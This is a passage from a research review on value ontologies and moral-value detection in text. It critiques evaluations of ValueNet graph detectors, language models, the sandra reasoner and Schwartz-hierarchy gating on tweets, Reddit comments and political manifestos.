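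2. Calculate the survey correlation *r*ᵢⱼ for the same pair. Some people give high ratings to everything, which makes all the values correlate, so the researcher first subtracts each person's average rating.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the survey correlations. A faithful graph should give a strongly negative result.
4. Shuffle the names of the values in the graph many times and repeat step 3, to see how often chance does as well. An ordinary significance test would be misleading, because the 171 pairs all come from the same 19 values.

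The axioms of the Schwartz module allow only a coarse measure of distance, because they place two values in the same group, in opposed groups, or in different groups that are not opposed. By this measure, self-direction of thought is as far from tolerance, which is close to it on the circle, as from power through resources, which is several places away. The result might still be clearly negative, since surveys support the broad opposition between groups well. But Schwartz refined the theory behind the groups with surveys of this kind, so a good result would mainly show that the builders copied the groups correctly.

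The test would be more interesting for the trigger graphs, which draw on dictionaries and frames. Two values could count as close if they share many triggers, or if a random walk from the triggers of one often reaches those of the other. There is reason to expect a poor result, because Hulpuș and colleagues found that such walks put "loyalty" near subversion, and because hedonism and stimulation have no WordNet senses to measure from. A poor result would be a reason for programmers not to treat closeness in a trigger graph as a sign that two values are compatible.

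Almost nothing in the moral foundations module can be tested, because no axiom relates one pair to another. But the links between the two theories can be. Feldman's wave predicts how strongly a foundation correlates with every value on the circle, and a researcher could compare that whole curve with the links a builder has entered.

Neither of the two ValueNet papers reports a structural test, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has run one on another value ontology. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* reports a related check, correlating Schwartz values from a questionnaire with values extracted from Reddit. This compares the text extraction method with a survey but does not test the distances between values in an ontology.

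### Testing for usefulness

To find out whether an ontology helps a program, a researcher has to run the same task with and without it, because a faithful ontology may add nothing and one with mistakes may still help. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) uses this kind of design to detect Schwartz's 19 values in news articles and political manifestos. It compares the effects of surrounding text, model size and retrieved moral knowledge on the same test sentences. The main measure is macro-F1, which averages the scores for each value, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. The results for each value show whether the added knowledge helps only with the common ones.

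Another useful control for an ontology would be to give the program a copy of the graph with the names of the values shuffled, so that it has the same size and shape but false content. If the program does equally well with the shuffled graph, the improvement came from something other than the facts about values, such as the extra input.

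## How accurately do value graphs find values in text?

In 2022, Asprino and colleagues ran a value graph and a neural model on the same labelled texts. This seems to be the first such comparison, and perhaps still the only one. They used only 6,075 tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which covers seven topics, because the code was too slow to process the rest. Three to eight trained annotators had labelled each tweet.

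Each tweet could carry any of ten moral labels, or the label "non-moral". A label counted as correct if at least half of the annotators chose it. Liberty and oppression were left out because the corpus has no labels for them.

Asprino and colleagues compared the ValueNet graph detector with a natural language inference model. The graph detector looks up a text's word senses, frames and entities among the stored triggers. The inference model is a neural network that predicts whether one statement follows from another. They gave it each tweet as the first statement and the name of a value as the second, and accepted every value that scored at least 90%. In another version, they first ran an emotion detector and added its result to the tweet, as in "This sentence is about joy sentiment." The combined version accepted any value that either of these had found. Neither the graph detector nor the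 inference model had been trained on moral labels.

### A near tie, and what it hides

These are the F1 scores, with the graph's precision and recall. The last row is an unweighted average calculated from the rows above it.

| Label | Random guessing | Inference model (combined) | Graph | Graph's precision | Graph's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| care | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| harm | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
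| fairness | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| cheating | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| loyalty | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| betrayal | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| authority | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| subversion | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| purity | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| degradation | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| non-moral | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
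| all eleven, weighted by frequency | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| ten moral labels, unweighted | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The two methods have nearly the same weighted average. But "non-moral" applies to roughly 44% of the tweets and carries about 38% of the weight, so more than half of the graph's 0.44 comes from that label. The detector assigns it whenever the lookup finds no trigger, which is counted as correct if the tweet has no moral content. On the ten moral labels alone, the scores drop to 0.27 for the graph and 0.32 for the inference model.

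The emotion step shows the same effect. It raised the inference model's overall score from 0.35 to 0.45, but the average for the ten moral labels was 0.32 with or without it. The whole gain came from the "non-moral" label, whose score rose from 0.33 to 0.62.

*Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024), a later study of Reddit comments, reports an even more extreme case. Its inference model scored 0.69 overall on comments about French politics, but only between 0.05 and 0.20 on each of the five moral foundations. Three quarters of the labels in that set were "non-moral".

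The 2022 comparison may also not have been like for like. Four people labelled the tweet "I have no respect for the home run king", for example, and split evenly between "non-moral" and "subversion", so both labels counted as correct. The graph detector cannot assign both. Asprino and colleagues therefore removed "non-moral" from every tweet that also carried a moral label and repeated the experiment, but they do not say which version produced the published graph scores. If only the graph detector was scored on the altered labels, the table slightly overstates its relative performance.

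The graph did best on harm, which Asprino and colleagues attribute to the breadth of the concept. Another possible explanation is that harm has far more triggers than most values. The result for betrayal is consistent with this. Betrayal has very few triggers, and the graph found only 17% of the cases, but it was right more than half of the time when it assigned the label.

The graph's poor result on fairness is harder to explain. It scored barely above chance, while the inference model had its best moral result on fairness. Five out of six tweets that the graph labelled with fairness did not have that label in the dataset, so a shortage of triggers is not the only problem. Some triggers may be poor signs of fairness in ordinary writing, as the frame for revenge probably is.

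### Six language models on Reddit

In 2025, Bulla and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the 2022 comparison, tested six language models on 5,594 comments about everyday life and US politics from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. They merged each value with its violation, which left five labels, and excluded "non-moral" from the average.

They tried two ways of asking. With a single prompt, the model had to decide whether the text was moral and name the foundations at the same time. With a double prompt, it first answered yes or no to the question of moral content, and got the question about foundations only after a yes. These are the weighted F1 scores:

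| Model | Single prompt | Double prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Mixtral (8 × 7 billion) | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Inference model (355 million) | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Every language model scored higher than the inference model when given the better of its prompts. With the single prompt, Mistral only tied with the inference model. Splitting the question nearly doubled Mistral's score, so a comparison based on one prompt can badly misjudge a small model. Adding examples to the prompt also helped, and twelve examples raised Mixtral's score from 0.43 to 0.48.

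With the double prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.69 for care and 0.53 for fairness, but only 0.38 for loyalty, 0.37 for purity and 0.30 for authority. It did better on everyday comments (0.61) than on US politics (0.49), where the annotators agreed less.

Bulla and colleagues also scored the models against the majority labels they used to score each annotator. On everyday comments, the average annotator reached 0.59. GPT-4 reached 0.66 with the double prompt and GPT-3.5 reached 0.63 with the single one, while the other models scored below the average annotator. GPT-4's lead was clear for care (0.83 against 0.73) and purity (0.39 against 0.29), but negligible for fairness and authority. Bulla and colleagues acknowledge that this test gives an advantage to a model that predicts typical answers.

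GPT-4 scored 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 obtained by taking the best annotator for each foundation. The largest gap was for authority, where the best annotator scored 0.67 and GPT-4 scored 0.23. But every recall figure for authority in that comparison is a multiple of one quarter, so the authority scores are probably based on about four comments.

### Why this does not settle the matter

Together, the two studies suggest that language models find values more accurately than the graph does. The graph was about level with an inference model in 2022, and GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as an inference model in 2025. But the inference models differed, as the earlier one had a cut-off of 90% and help from an emotion detector, while the later one had a cut-off of 50% and no emotion detector.

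The texts also differed. FRED, the graph detector's parser, has trouble with tweets, so the detector might do better on Reddit. It might also do worse, because longer comments create more chances to match an irrelevant trigger.

Bulla and colleagues describe the graph method in their review of earlier work but did not run it, even though two of them, De Giorgis and Gangemi, had already done much of the work. For a coverage test, the two had turned part of the same Reddit corpus into graphs, and a test version of their detector looked up the moral foundations. But they published no F1 scores for the foundations.

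### Newer models on the same tweets

The best evidence since then comes from the Twitter corpus that the graph was tested on. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared language models with DeBERTa, a much smaller neural network fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. Averaged over the five foundations, DeBERTa's F1 was 0.74 on tweets and 0.58 on Reddit comments, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.53 and 0.46. DeBERTa still scored higher when trained on one corpus and tested on the other, with 0.60 on tweets and 0.49 on Reddit.

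DeBERTa's lead may be somewhat inflated. Its published recall does not match its published rate of missed cases, so the two figures must come from different cut-offs, perhaps each chosen to improve the figure reported. The language models answered only yes or no, so they had no cut-off to adjust.

Claude's F1 of 0.53 is not directly comparable with the graph's 0.27, because F1 depends heavily on how common a label is. Skórski and Landowska counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator marked it. Their error rates imply that care was present in about 41% of the tweets under this rule. In the 2022 test, care and harm together covered at most about 22%. Under the looser rule, a program that assigned all five foundations to every tweet would have an average F1 of about 0.48, only slightly below Claude's.

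Balanced accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison. It averages the share of real cases that a detector finds and the share of other texts that it correctly leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of real cases found + share of other texts left alone)

Random guessing scores 0.50 however common the label is. The figures below are averages for the Twitter corpus. The 2022 figures are estimated from the published precision and recall, using the random guesser's precision to measure how common each label was.

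| Detector | How the correct labels were decided | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Graph (2022) | at least half of the annotators | 0.61 |
| Combined inference model (2022) | at least half of the annotators | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | any annotator | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa trained on Reddit | any annotator | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa trained on tweets | any annotator | 0.81 |
| Average annotator | statistical estimate | 0.70 |
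| Claude Sonnet 4 | statistical estimate | 0.82 |

The graph scored lowest. It had the harder task of distinguishing values from their violations. Merging each value with its violation would probably raise the graph's score, since a tweet about cheating that it had labelled with fairness would then count as correct. But the inference model also had to make this distinction and still scored higher.

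The table has two very different results for Claude on the same tweets, both from Skórski and Landowska. In their first paper, they concluded that language models miss too much moral content. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), published a month later, they reported the higher figure and concluded that language models miss far less than people do and typically rank among the top quarter of annotators.

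The change is largely due to how they decided which labels were correct. In the later paper, they estimated the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together. The probability that the correct answer for a text is *k* (foundation present or absent) is:

Pr(*k*) ∝ *π*(*k*) × ∏ⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ | *k*)

Here *π*(*k*) is how common *k* is, *y*ⱼ is the answer that annotator *j* gave, and *θ*ⱼ is the probability that this annotator gives that answer when *k* is correct. A "yes" from an annotator who rarely says yes by mistake therefore gets a lot of weight.

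This is more sensible than trusting any single annotator, but there is a catch. Skórski and Landowska included the language model as one more annotator, so its answers helped to determine the labels it was scored against. A rough example with their average error rates for tweets shows how much this can matter:

1. Suppose that a foundation is present in one tweet in five. The average annotator finds it half of the time, and sees it by mistake in about 8% of the other tweets.
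2. If one of three such annotators says yes, the probability that the foundation is present is about 32%, so the estimated answer is no.
3. Claude finds about 88% of cases and says yes by mistake in about 24% of the rest. If Claude also says yes, the probability rises to about 63%.
4. The estimated answer is now yes, and Claude's label counts as correct.

Bulla and colleagues avoided this: when they tested a person, they left that person out of the majority. Skórski and Landowska do have some independent support for their conclusion. An outside expert checked posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the models in most cases. The check used one expert and selected posts, so it shows that annotators miss some moral content but not how much.

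*MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the graph out of its comparison. It cites the 2022 graph detector but compares a fine-tuned network with a word list. The list is an enlarged version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, so it is distantly related to the trigger graph. On pooled posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, a single network for all five foundations averaged 0.56, against 0.34 for the list. The network's scores dropped sharply on a platform it had not been trained on.

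The comparison systems in *Less Is Moral* (2026) include the fine-tuned networks MoralBERT and Mformer, and two versions of the language model GPT-4o mini, one using prompts alone and the other fine-tuned on 30,000 labelled texts. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has compared a value graph directly with any of these systems.

The graph has probably fallen further behind since 2022. It no longer has the advantage of needing no labelled examples, because a prompted language model doesn't need them either. The language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

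### What a traceable reason is worth

The remaining argument for the graph is that its labels can be traced. Asprino and colleagues published the triggers for each tweet next to the predicted labels. Someone who has to justify a particular label might reasonably accept a lower score to have that record.

A trace is most useful when the label is wrong, because it gives the user grounds for rejecting the label. But its usefulness has limits. Judging by the published rates, the graph assigned about 4,200 moral labels to the 6,075 tweets, and about 1,450 of them matched the annotators' labels. If a user checked every trace and always agreed with the annotators, they would remove all of the roughly 2,750 wrong labels, which would take 35 hours at half a minute per label.

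But the annotators had also chosen about 2,900 labels that the graph never assigned, and nothing alerts the user to a missing label. Even after this perfect check, the graph would have found only a third of the moral labels. Its F1, pooled over all ten, would rise from about 0.34 to 0.50.

Real users will miss some errors when they check labels, and a trace can make a wrong label seem more justified than it is. The graph's builders could see that the word "Muslim" had produced a purity label, and still defended it. Ordinary users know the graph less well, so they could probably convince themselves to accept a bad link too.

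Traces are more useful to a graph's maintainers, who can use them to repair faulty links and to check whether a label was missed because FRED dropped the relevant word or because the graph had no trigger for it.

Language models can also give reasons, which are often easier to read. In one example from Skórski and Landowska, Claude assigned all five moral foundations to a comment about a therapist who had broken a confidence. Its stated reason for sanctity was that the comment treats confidentiality in therapy as sacred. The comment calls the behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful", but nothing in it suggests that anything is sacred.

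The reason the model gives for its label sounds plausible, but a reader can't tell whether it had anything to do with how the model chose that label. A graph has an advantage here because its trace shows the actual steps from word to label.

Trained classifiers can also be partly explained. Bulla and colleagues describe Tomea, a method by Enrico Liscio and colleagues that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision. Unlike the graph, Tomea doesn't show which sense or frame was involved, but it would reveal a classifier that treated "Muslim" as a sign of purity.

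How useful the trace is depends on the task. A detector that finds 11% of appeals to fairness is unsuitable for counting them in a million posts, however well the trace explains each label. The trace is more useful to a moderator who has to defend one label to the person who wrote the post, and who can spend the half minute it takes to check.

Asprino and colleagues report no user test of whether traces help such people, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has run one on a value graph. A researcher could easily test this by showing people a mix of correct and incorrect labels, some without any explanation, some with the graph's trace, and some with a reason written by a language model. The trace would be useful if it helped people reject more of the incorrect labels without also rejecting more of the correct ones.

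## Does the structure of a value theory improve a trained classifier?

A builder can combine a value graph with a classifier trained on labelled examples, using the structure of a value theory at either the classifier's input or its output. At the input, a reasoner scores how well a sentence fits each value, and the classifier receives those scores along with the words. At the output, the theory limits which labels the classifier may assign. For instance, a program might allow the label "tradition" only if it has already placed the sentence under conservation.

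Researchers have reported a large gain from the input method, but that gain was on sentences written by a language model. The output method has mostly lowered scores slightly on news articles and manifestos that people labelled.

### Partial credit for a value

Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024) describe *Sandra*, a reasoner for the description-and-situation pattern, in which a case satisfies a schema if its parts fill the schema's roles. They object that ordinary logical reasoners draw no conclusion when some roles are empty, and report a contradiction when a case falls under two classes declared disjoint. Sandra instead gives each schema a score between 0 and 1, and one case can score highly on conflicting schemas. Patriotism could therefore count partly as conservation and partly as self-transcendence without making the ontology inconsistent.

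Sandra gives each role its own dimension in a vector space. (A role that is a kind of some broader role also gets a 1 in the broader role's dimension.) The vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for the roles it fills. To score a value, sandra looks for the weighted sum of that value's role vectors that comes closest to the sentence's vector, and counts the roles with a positive weight:

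score = (roles of the value with a positive weight) / (all roles of the value)

Suppose the only roles are agent, victim and beneficiary. Harm has the roles agent and victim, and care has the roles agent and beneficiary. In "The guard hit the prisoner", the guard is the agent and the prisoner is the victim, so the sentence's vector is (1, 1, 0). Harm's role vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which add up to the sentence's vector with a weight of 1 each. Both weights are positive, so harm scores 2/2. Care's role vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and only the first gets a positive weight, so care scores 1/2.

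| Sentence | Roles filled | Harm | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard hit the prisoner. | agent, victim | 1 | 0.5 |
| The nurse fed the prisoner. | agent, beneficiary | 0.5 | 1 |
| The guard hit the prisoner to protect the nurse. | agent, victim, beneficiary | 1 | 1 |
| The guard sneezed. | agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third sentence involves both harm and care, which is the kind of case sandra is for. The fourth shows a weakness in the scoring. A sneeze gets half marks for both values because each has an agent. The score also ignores who fills which role, so "The prisoner hit the guard" would get the same scores as the first sentence.

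A neural network can't learn from a plain count, because small changes in its output usually leave the count unchanged. So Lazzari and colleagues replace the count with a function that changes gradually, which lets a network use sandra as one of its layers.

Their first tests did not involve values. In a puzzle where the network picks the missing picture from eight options, sandra raised accuracy from 27% to 46% for pictures with a single shape in the centre. For the other six layouts, it added between 0 and 2.5 percentage points, and accuracy with or without sandra stayed close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. On rotated pictures of clothes, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 9.4, but the network with the largest gain also had nearly three times as many parameters as it did without sandra. Lazzari and colleagues warn that having a suitable ontology does not guarantee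 better performance.

### Ten thousand generated sentences

Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Moral Values*, then used sandra to classify sentences by moral foundation. They used ten labels, treating values and violations separately and leaving out liberty and betrayal for lack of suitable frames. Each label has about 51 roles, from a pool of 513.

The experiment needed sentences with their roles already marked, so they had a language model write them:

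1. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, three example sentences chosen to express one value. Each example came with a list of its fragments and their roles.
2. They asked for a new sentence in the same format, with certain roles in it. They drew between 2 and 15 of these at random from the roles of all the values. The prompt never mentioned values.
3. They collected 1,000 sentences for each value, or 10,000 in total.
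4. They discarded 1,166 sentences with made-up roles, and others that their parser could not read. This left 6,844.
5. Sandra used the marked roles to score every sentence for each value.
6. They trained eight kinds of classifier on two thirds of the sentences and tested them on the rest. The correct answer was the value that the examples in the prompt expressed.

The classifiers received sandra's scores, features of the text, or both. One set of text features was TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The other came from sBERT, a pretrained network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. These are the accuracies for six of the classifiers:

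| Classifier | Sandra only | Words only | Words and sandra | sBERT only | sBERT and sandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Small neural network | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
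| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. LightGBM had the best result, and adding sandra's scores to the word features raised its accuracy from 0.45 to 0.62. With about 2,280 test sentences, sampling error does not explain a gain that large. But the gain depends on the classifier. Adding the scores to the word features raised the neural network's accuracy by only two points and lowered that of naive Bayes by one.

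### What the classifier learned to predict

The classifier had to identify which examples had been in the prompt, which is a different task from finding the values that people see in a sentence. No person checked whether the sentences expressed the intended values, but Lazzari and colleagues did check their emotional tone. Sentences from the prompts for fairness and loyalty were positive on average, and those for cheating and oppression were more negative. This suggests that the sentences reflect the difference between values and violations, but it can't show that a "loyalty" sentence is about loyalty rather than fairness.

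One reason for doubt is that only 30% of the sentences got their highest Sandra score on the value from their prompt. Lazzari and colleagues explain that the values share many roles, so a sentence often fits several of them about equally well. The way the score is calculated probably makes this worse. Even a sentence with 15 roles can fill at most 29% of a description with 51, so all the scores are low and small differences determine which value scores highest. Values with few roles also have an advantage, because a common role such as time adds 1/20 to the score of a value with 20 roles but only 1/80 to the score of one with 80.

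If picking the top score is right 30% of the time, a classifier that uses only these scores can still reach 50% by learning the typical pattern of scores for each prompt. That pattern need not make sense as an explanation. In the logistic regression that combined words with sandra's scores, the score for *care* counted most towards subversion, and the score for *fairness* counted most towards loyalty. A user who asked why a sentence was labelled "subversion" might therefore be told that it fits the description of care. Authority was the only value whose own score was among its ten strongest features.

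Lazzari and colleagues take such results as a sign that the ontology needs finer distinctions. That is a sensible use of them and may be the study's most valuable result, but it doesn't fit well with their claim that the method makes classification explainable.

The prompt may also have influenced the roles. It gave Mistral three marked examples for one value, and Mistral then wrote each sentence and marked its roles in the same output. Mistral also added roles that nobody had asked for. If the examples for cheating contain a perpetrator, the model will tend to write sentences with perpetrators and to use that label for them. Sandra would then get part of its information from the examples, and ordinary newspaper text would not contain that information. It is hard to tell how large this effect is, because sentences about cheating may well have more perpetrators anyway.

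The word features have similar traces. "Dimly" and "lit" were among the strongest signs of loyalty, and "john" was a sign of several values. One of the strongest words for care was "arguer1", which looks like a role label accidentally included in some sentences.

Two further controls would show whether the theory of values contributed anything:

- *Raw roles*: give the classifier the marked roles directly, without any descriptions of values. If it does as well as with sandra, the gain comes from the role labels.
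- *Random descriptions*: replace the ten values with ten random sets of roles of the same sizes. If the gain remains, any summary of the roles would have done as well.

Lazzari and colleagues report neither. The raw roles could easily do at least as well as sandra's scores, since sandra computes the scores from them and discards most of the detail.

The baselines were also weak. Lazzari and colleagues say their method outperforms approaches based on large language models, but the only pretrained model in the comparison was sBERT, which supplied fixed features to simple classifiers. They did not test a prompted language model or a transformer fine-tuned on the same sentences. sBERT also received only the text, while sandra had the role labels as well.

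On real text, sandra would need a separate program to mark the roles. Lazzari and colleagues built one for an online demonstration, but they point out that it cannot label a sentence "non-moral", because nearly every sentence has an agent or some other general role. The sneezing guard example has the same problem. Yet half of the sentences in ordinary collections may express no value. Lazzari and colleagues acknowledge that their generated sentences may not represent real ones and plan to test on human-labelled data. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has done so.

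### Schwartz's groups as gates

Tests of the output method have used much better data. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso used 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, which annotators had labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. The sentences are in English, though most were machine-translated from eight other languages. About half express no value.

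Yeste and Rosso used the same eight broad categories as the ValueNet ontology's Schwartz module (four groups, two focuses and two attitudes). One classifier predicts whether a sentence belongs to a category, another predicts the narrow values, and a gate combines the two. If *p*(*v*) is the predicted probability of value *v*, *p*(*c*) is that of its category, and *τ* is a threshold, the gated probability is:

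*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) if *p*(*c*) ≥ *τ*, and 0 otherwise

The baseline was a direct classifier that predicted the narrow values without a gate. All these classifiers were versions of DeBERTa, the fine-tuned network that also did well on moral foundations. The table gives macro-F1 over the values in each category and Yeste and Rosso's best F1 for detecting the category itself.

| Category used as a gate | Values in it | F1 for the category | Values with gate | Values without gate | Significant loss? |
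|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| growth | 11 | 0.54 | 0.271 | 0.286 | yes |
| self-protection | 10 | 0.62 | 0.306 | 0.321 | yes |
| social focus | 10 | 0.59 | 0.326 | 0.330 | no |
| personal focus | 9 | 0.54 | 0.287 | 0.305 | yes |
| openness to change | 4 | 0.34 | 0.235 | 0.240 | no |
| conservation | 7 | 0.50 | 0.297 | 0.301 | no |
| self-transcendence | 6 | 0.53 | 0.307 | 0.302 | no |
| self-enhancement | 5 | 0.48 | 0.320 | 0.338 | yes |

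The gate lowered the score for seven of the eight categories, and four of these losses were statistically significant. The score for self-transcendence rose, but not significantly. All the differences are below two points, and Yeste and Rosso advise caution about differences this small. They trained each system only once, and their significance test resamples the test sentences, so it does not account for variation between training runs. It is safer to conclude that the gates did not help than that they made the classifiers worse.

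### Why a sound hierarchy can do harm

In this experiment, Yeste and Rosso computed the category labels from the value labels, so every sentence labelled with tradition also counts as conservation, and the labels never contradict the hierarchy. If the gate always had the correct categories, it could only remove mistakes.

But the program has to predict the category, and its prediction is often wrong. When it misses conservation in a sentence about an old festival, the gate sets tradition to zero, even if the value classifier gave it a probability of 95%. The gate can't add cases of tradition that the value classifier missed, so with the same value classifier and threshold, the share of real cases found can only stay the same or fall.

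The gate has to remove a lot of wrong labels to compensate. Suppose that 100 sentences express tradition. The direct classifier labels 100 sentences with it, and 40 of these labels are right. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × right labels / (assigned labels + real cases)

This gives 80 / 200, or 0.40. If the gate lets through 28 of the 40 right labels, the total number of assigned labels has to fall to 40 to keep the same F1, because 56 / 140 is also 0.40. Only 12 of those can be wrong, down from 60. The gate would have to remove 80% of the wrong labels while removing only 30% of the right ones.

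Lowering the value classifier's threshold can recover some of the lost cases, but only among sentences that pass the gate. Yeste and Rosso tried a range of thresholds.

The gate is also unlikely to be so selective, because it has little information that the value classifier lacks. Both are the same kind of network trained on the same sentences, and the gate's labels are derived from the value labels. When a sentence only faintly hints at tradition, the gate has to detect conservation from the same hint.

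A program normally uses a taxonomy to add the broad label after it has found the narrow one. Gating reverses this order. The normal order is much safer, because an added "conservation" label is wrong only if the "tradition" label was already wrong.

### An easier question for the gate

A gate might do better with a simpler task. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested a gate that detects only whether a sentence expresses any of the 19 values. They used the same data and trained each DeBERTa system three times. The gate's F1 on this task was 0.73, higher than that of any category detector.

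The gated system still scored lower than the direct classifier, with a macro-F1 of 0.302 over the 19 values compared with 0.315. It also used features from a dictionary of moral justifications, and a direct classifier with the same features scored 0.316.

Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the value classifier behind the gate was trained only on sentences with at least one value, while the direct classifier was trained on all sentences. A classifier trained without any sentences that have no values will tend to assign a value to whatever the gate lets through, so the training data may account for part of the 0.014 loss.

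A gate can also look much better than it is. When Yeste and Rosso put this kind of gate in front of the detectors for growth and self-protection, macro-F1 on the validation data rose from 0.58 to 0.77. But they calculated the higher figure only on sentences that passed the gate, which excluded most sentences without values. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate. Scores with and without a hierarchy are comparable only if they cover the same sentences.

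Lowering the threshold for assigning a label improved the direct classifier more than any gate did, and it required no theory of values. By default, a classifier assigns a label when its probability is at least 0.5, but the probabilities for rare values seldom get that high. When Yeste and Rosso chose a lower threshold on the validation data, usually about 0.3, the direct classifier's macro-F1 rose from 0.282 to 0.315. The gain appeared in all three training runs, and again with a different network. Researchers who tune the threshold only for the system with added structure could easily attribute this gain to the structure.

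### Softer uses of the circle

In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) placed the 19 values of Schwartz's theory at equal distances around a circle and tried two methods that use the theory without forbidding any label.

One was a training penalty that grew with the distance between the predicted and correct values on Schwartz's circle. It brought small gains, but the gains were just as large when the values were placed around the circle in random order. This counts against the theory, since the gains did not come from Schwartz's order. The sandra study lacked this kind of control.

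The other method keeps the same classifier but changes how the program picks the final set of labels. A value's margin is how far its probability is above its threshold, in log-odds. The program scores a set of labels by summing their margins, adding at most 0.1 for each pair of close neighbours, and subtracting 0.2 for each pair of opposites and 0.02 for each label after the first. It then picks the set with the highest score.

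Suppose a sentence has a margin of 0.90 for conformity to rules and 0.15 for stimulation, which lie on opposite sides of the circle. Ordinary thresholds would assign both labels. With the penalties, the pair scores 0.90 + 0.15 − 0.22, or 0.83, while conformity alone scores 0.90, so the program drops stimulation. If the margin for stimulation were 0.50, the pair would score 1.18 and both labels would stay. A sentence about breaking the rules for a thrill can therefore still get both if the evidence is strong enough.

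This method made the labels more coherent with the circle: fewer of the wrong labels were on the opposite side from the right ones. Neither a random order of values nor distances based on how often values occur together had this effect. That result is less impressive because Yeste and Rosso measured coherence with the true circle, and there was little reason to expect a scrambled circle to improve it. The method did not raise F1. It also did not lower F1, but they had picked the settings partly to keep F1 close to its best value on the validation data.

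So the circle changed which mistakes the program made without making it more accurate overall. This could still be useful, because someone who studies political speeches would probably rather have a program confuse tolerance with concern for all people than with power.

### Where structure has room to help

The size of the gain in the sandra study probably depends largely on the baseline. It used word counts, which contain no information about who did what to whom, and the role labels added that information. A fine-tuned transformer can learn much of this from the sentence. When Yeste and Rosso added features from a psychological word list to their direct classifier, macro-F1 rose from 0.315 to 0.320, a difference too small to separate from the variation between training runs. Topic features did no better.

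They give a good reason for this: word lists help most with values that have a distinctive vocabulary, and the network already finds those. Protection of nature appears in only 2% of the sentences but had the highest F1, at 0.58. Self-direction of action is more common, at 3.5%, but scored only 0.22 because people express it in many different ways. Features based on roles might do better than word lists on a value like that, since making one's own decision is a kind of situation, not a set of words. None of these studies tested this.

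The hierarchy was even less useful. It places tradition under conservation, which is correct but doesn't help the network recognise tradition. Rules about which values go together could also do little, because only 901 of the 14,569 test sentences had more than one value. Schwartz's circle describes which priorities people tend to hold together, so it may be more useful for judging a whole manifesto, or everything one politician has said.

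The network also seems to learn some of the circle without help. After adjusting for how common each value is, Yeste and Rosso found that their best system tended to confuse values that lie close together on the circle. The ten most easily confused pairs were 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 expected by chance. The correlation across all pairs was weak (−0.18), so a theory can still add something, at least in deciding which errors are serious.

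To connect the two lines of work, a researcher could give sandra's scores to a fine-tuned DeBERTa on human-labelled sentences. A separate program without access to the value labels would mark the roles. The researcher would tune the thresholds of every version in the same way and compare the network alone with versions that also receive the raw roles, sandra's scores, or scores from random descriptions. Any improvement could be credited to the theory only if sandra's scores helped more than both the raw roles and the scores from random descriptions.

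## What can a software agent do with a value ontology?

A classifier only has to name the values in a sentence. A software agent, such as a care robot or a character in a game, has to choose what to do next. Before it chooses, it could put four questions to an ontology:

1. Which values does each possible action serve, and which does it set back?
2. Whose values are they?
3. Which norms apply, and which values do those norms serve? (A norm is a rule or law about how agents should act.)
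4. Which of these values and norms conflict?

### From language to decisions

A program can use the ValueNet ontology to answer only part of this list. De Giorgis and colleagues built it partly for value detection, so a program can look up what the word "secret" triggers, but it can't determine from the result whether telling a particular secret to a particular person would serve a value or damage it.

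ValueNet's core module can record who is committed to a value, which helps with the second question, but it helps less with norms. De Giorgis and Damiano describe each moral foundation as a prescription paired with its violation, but a prescription like "be fair" is too general to determine which of two patients a robot should help first.

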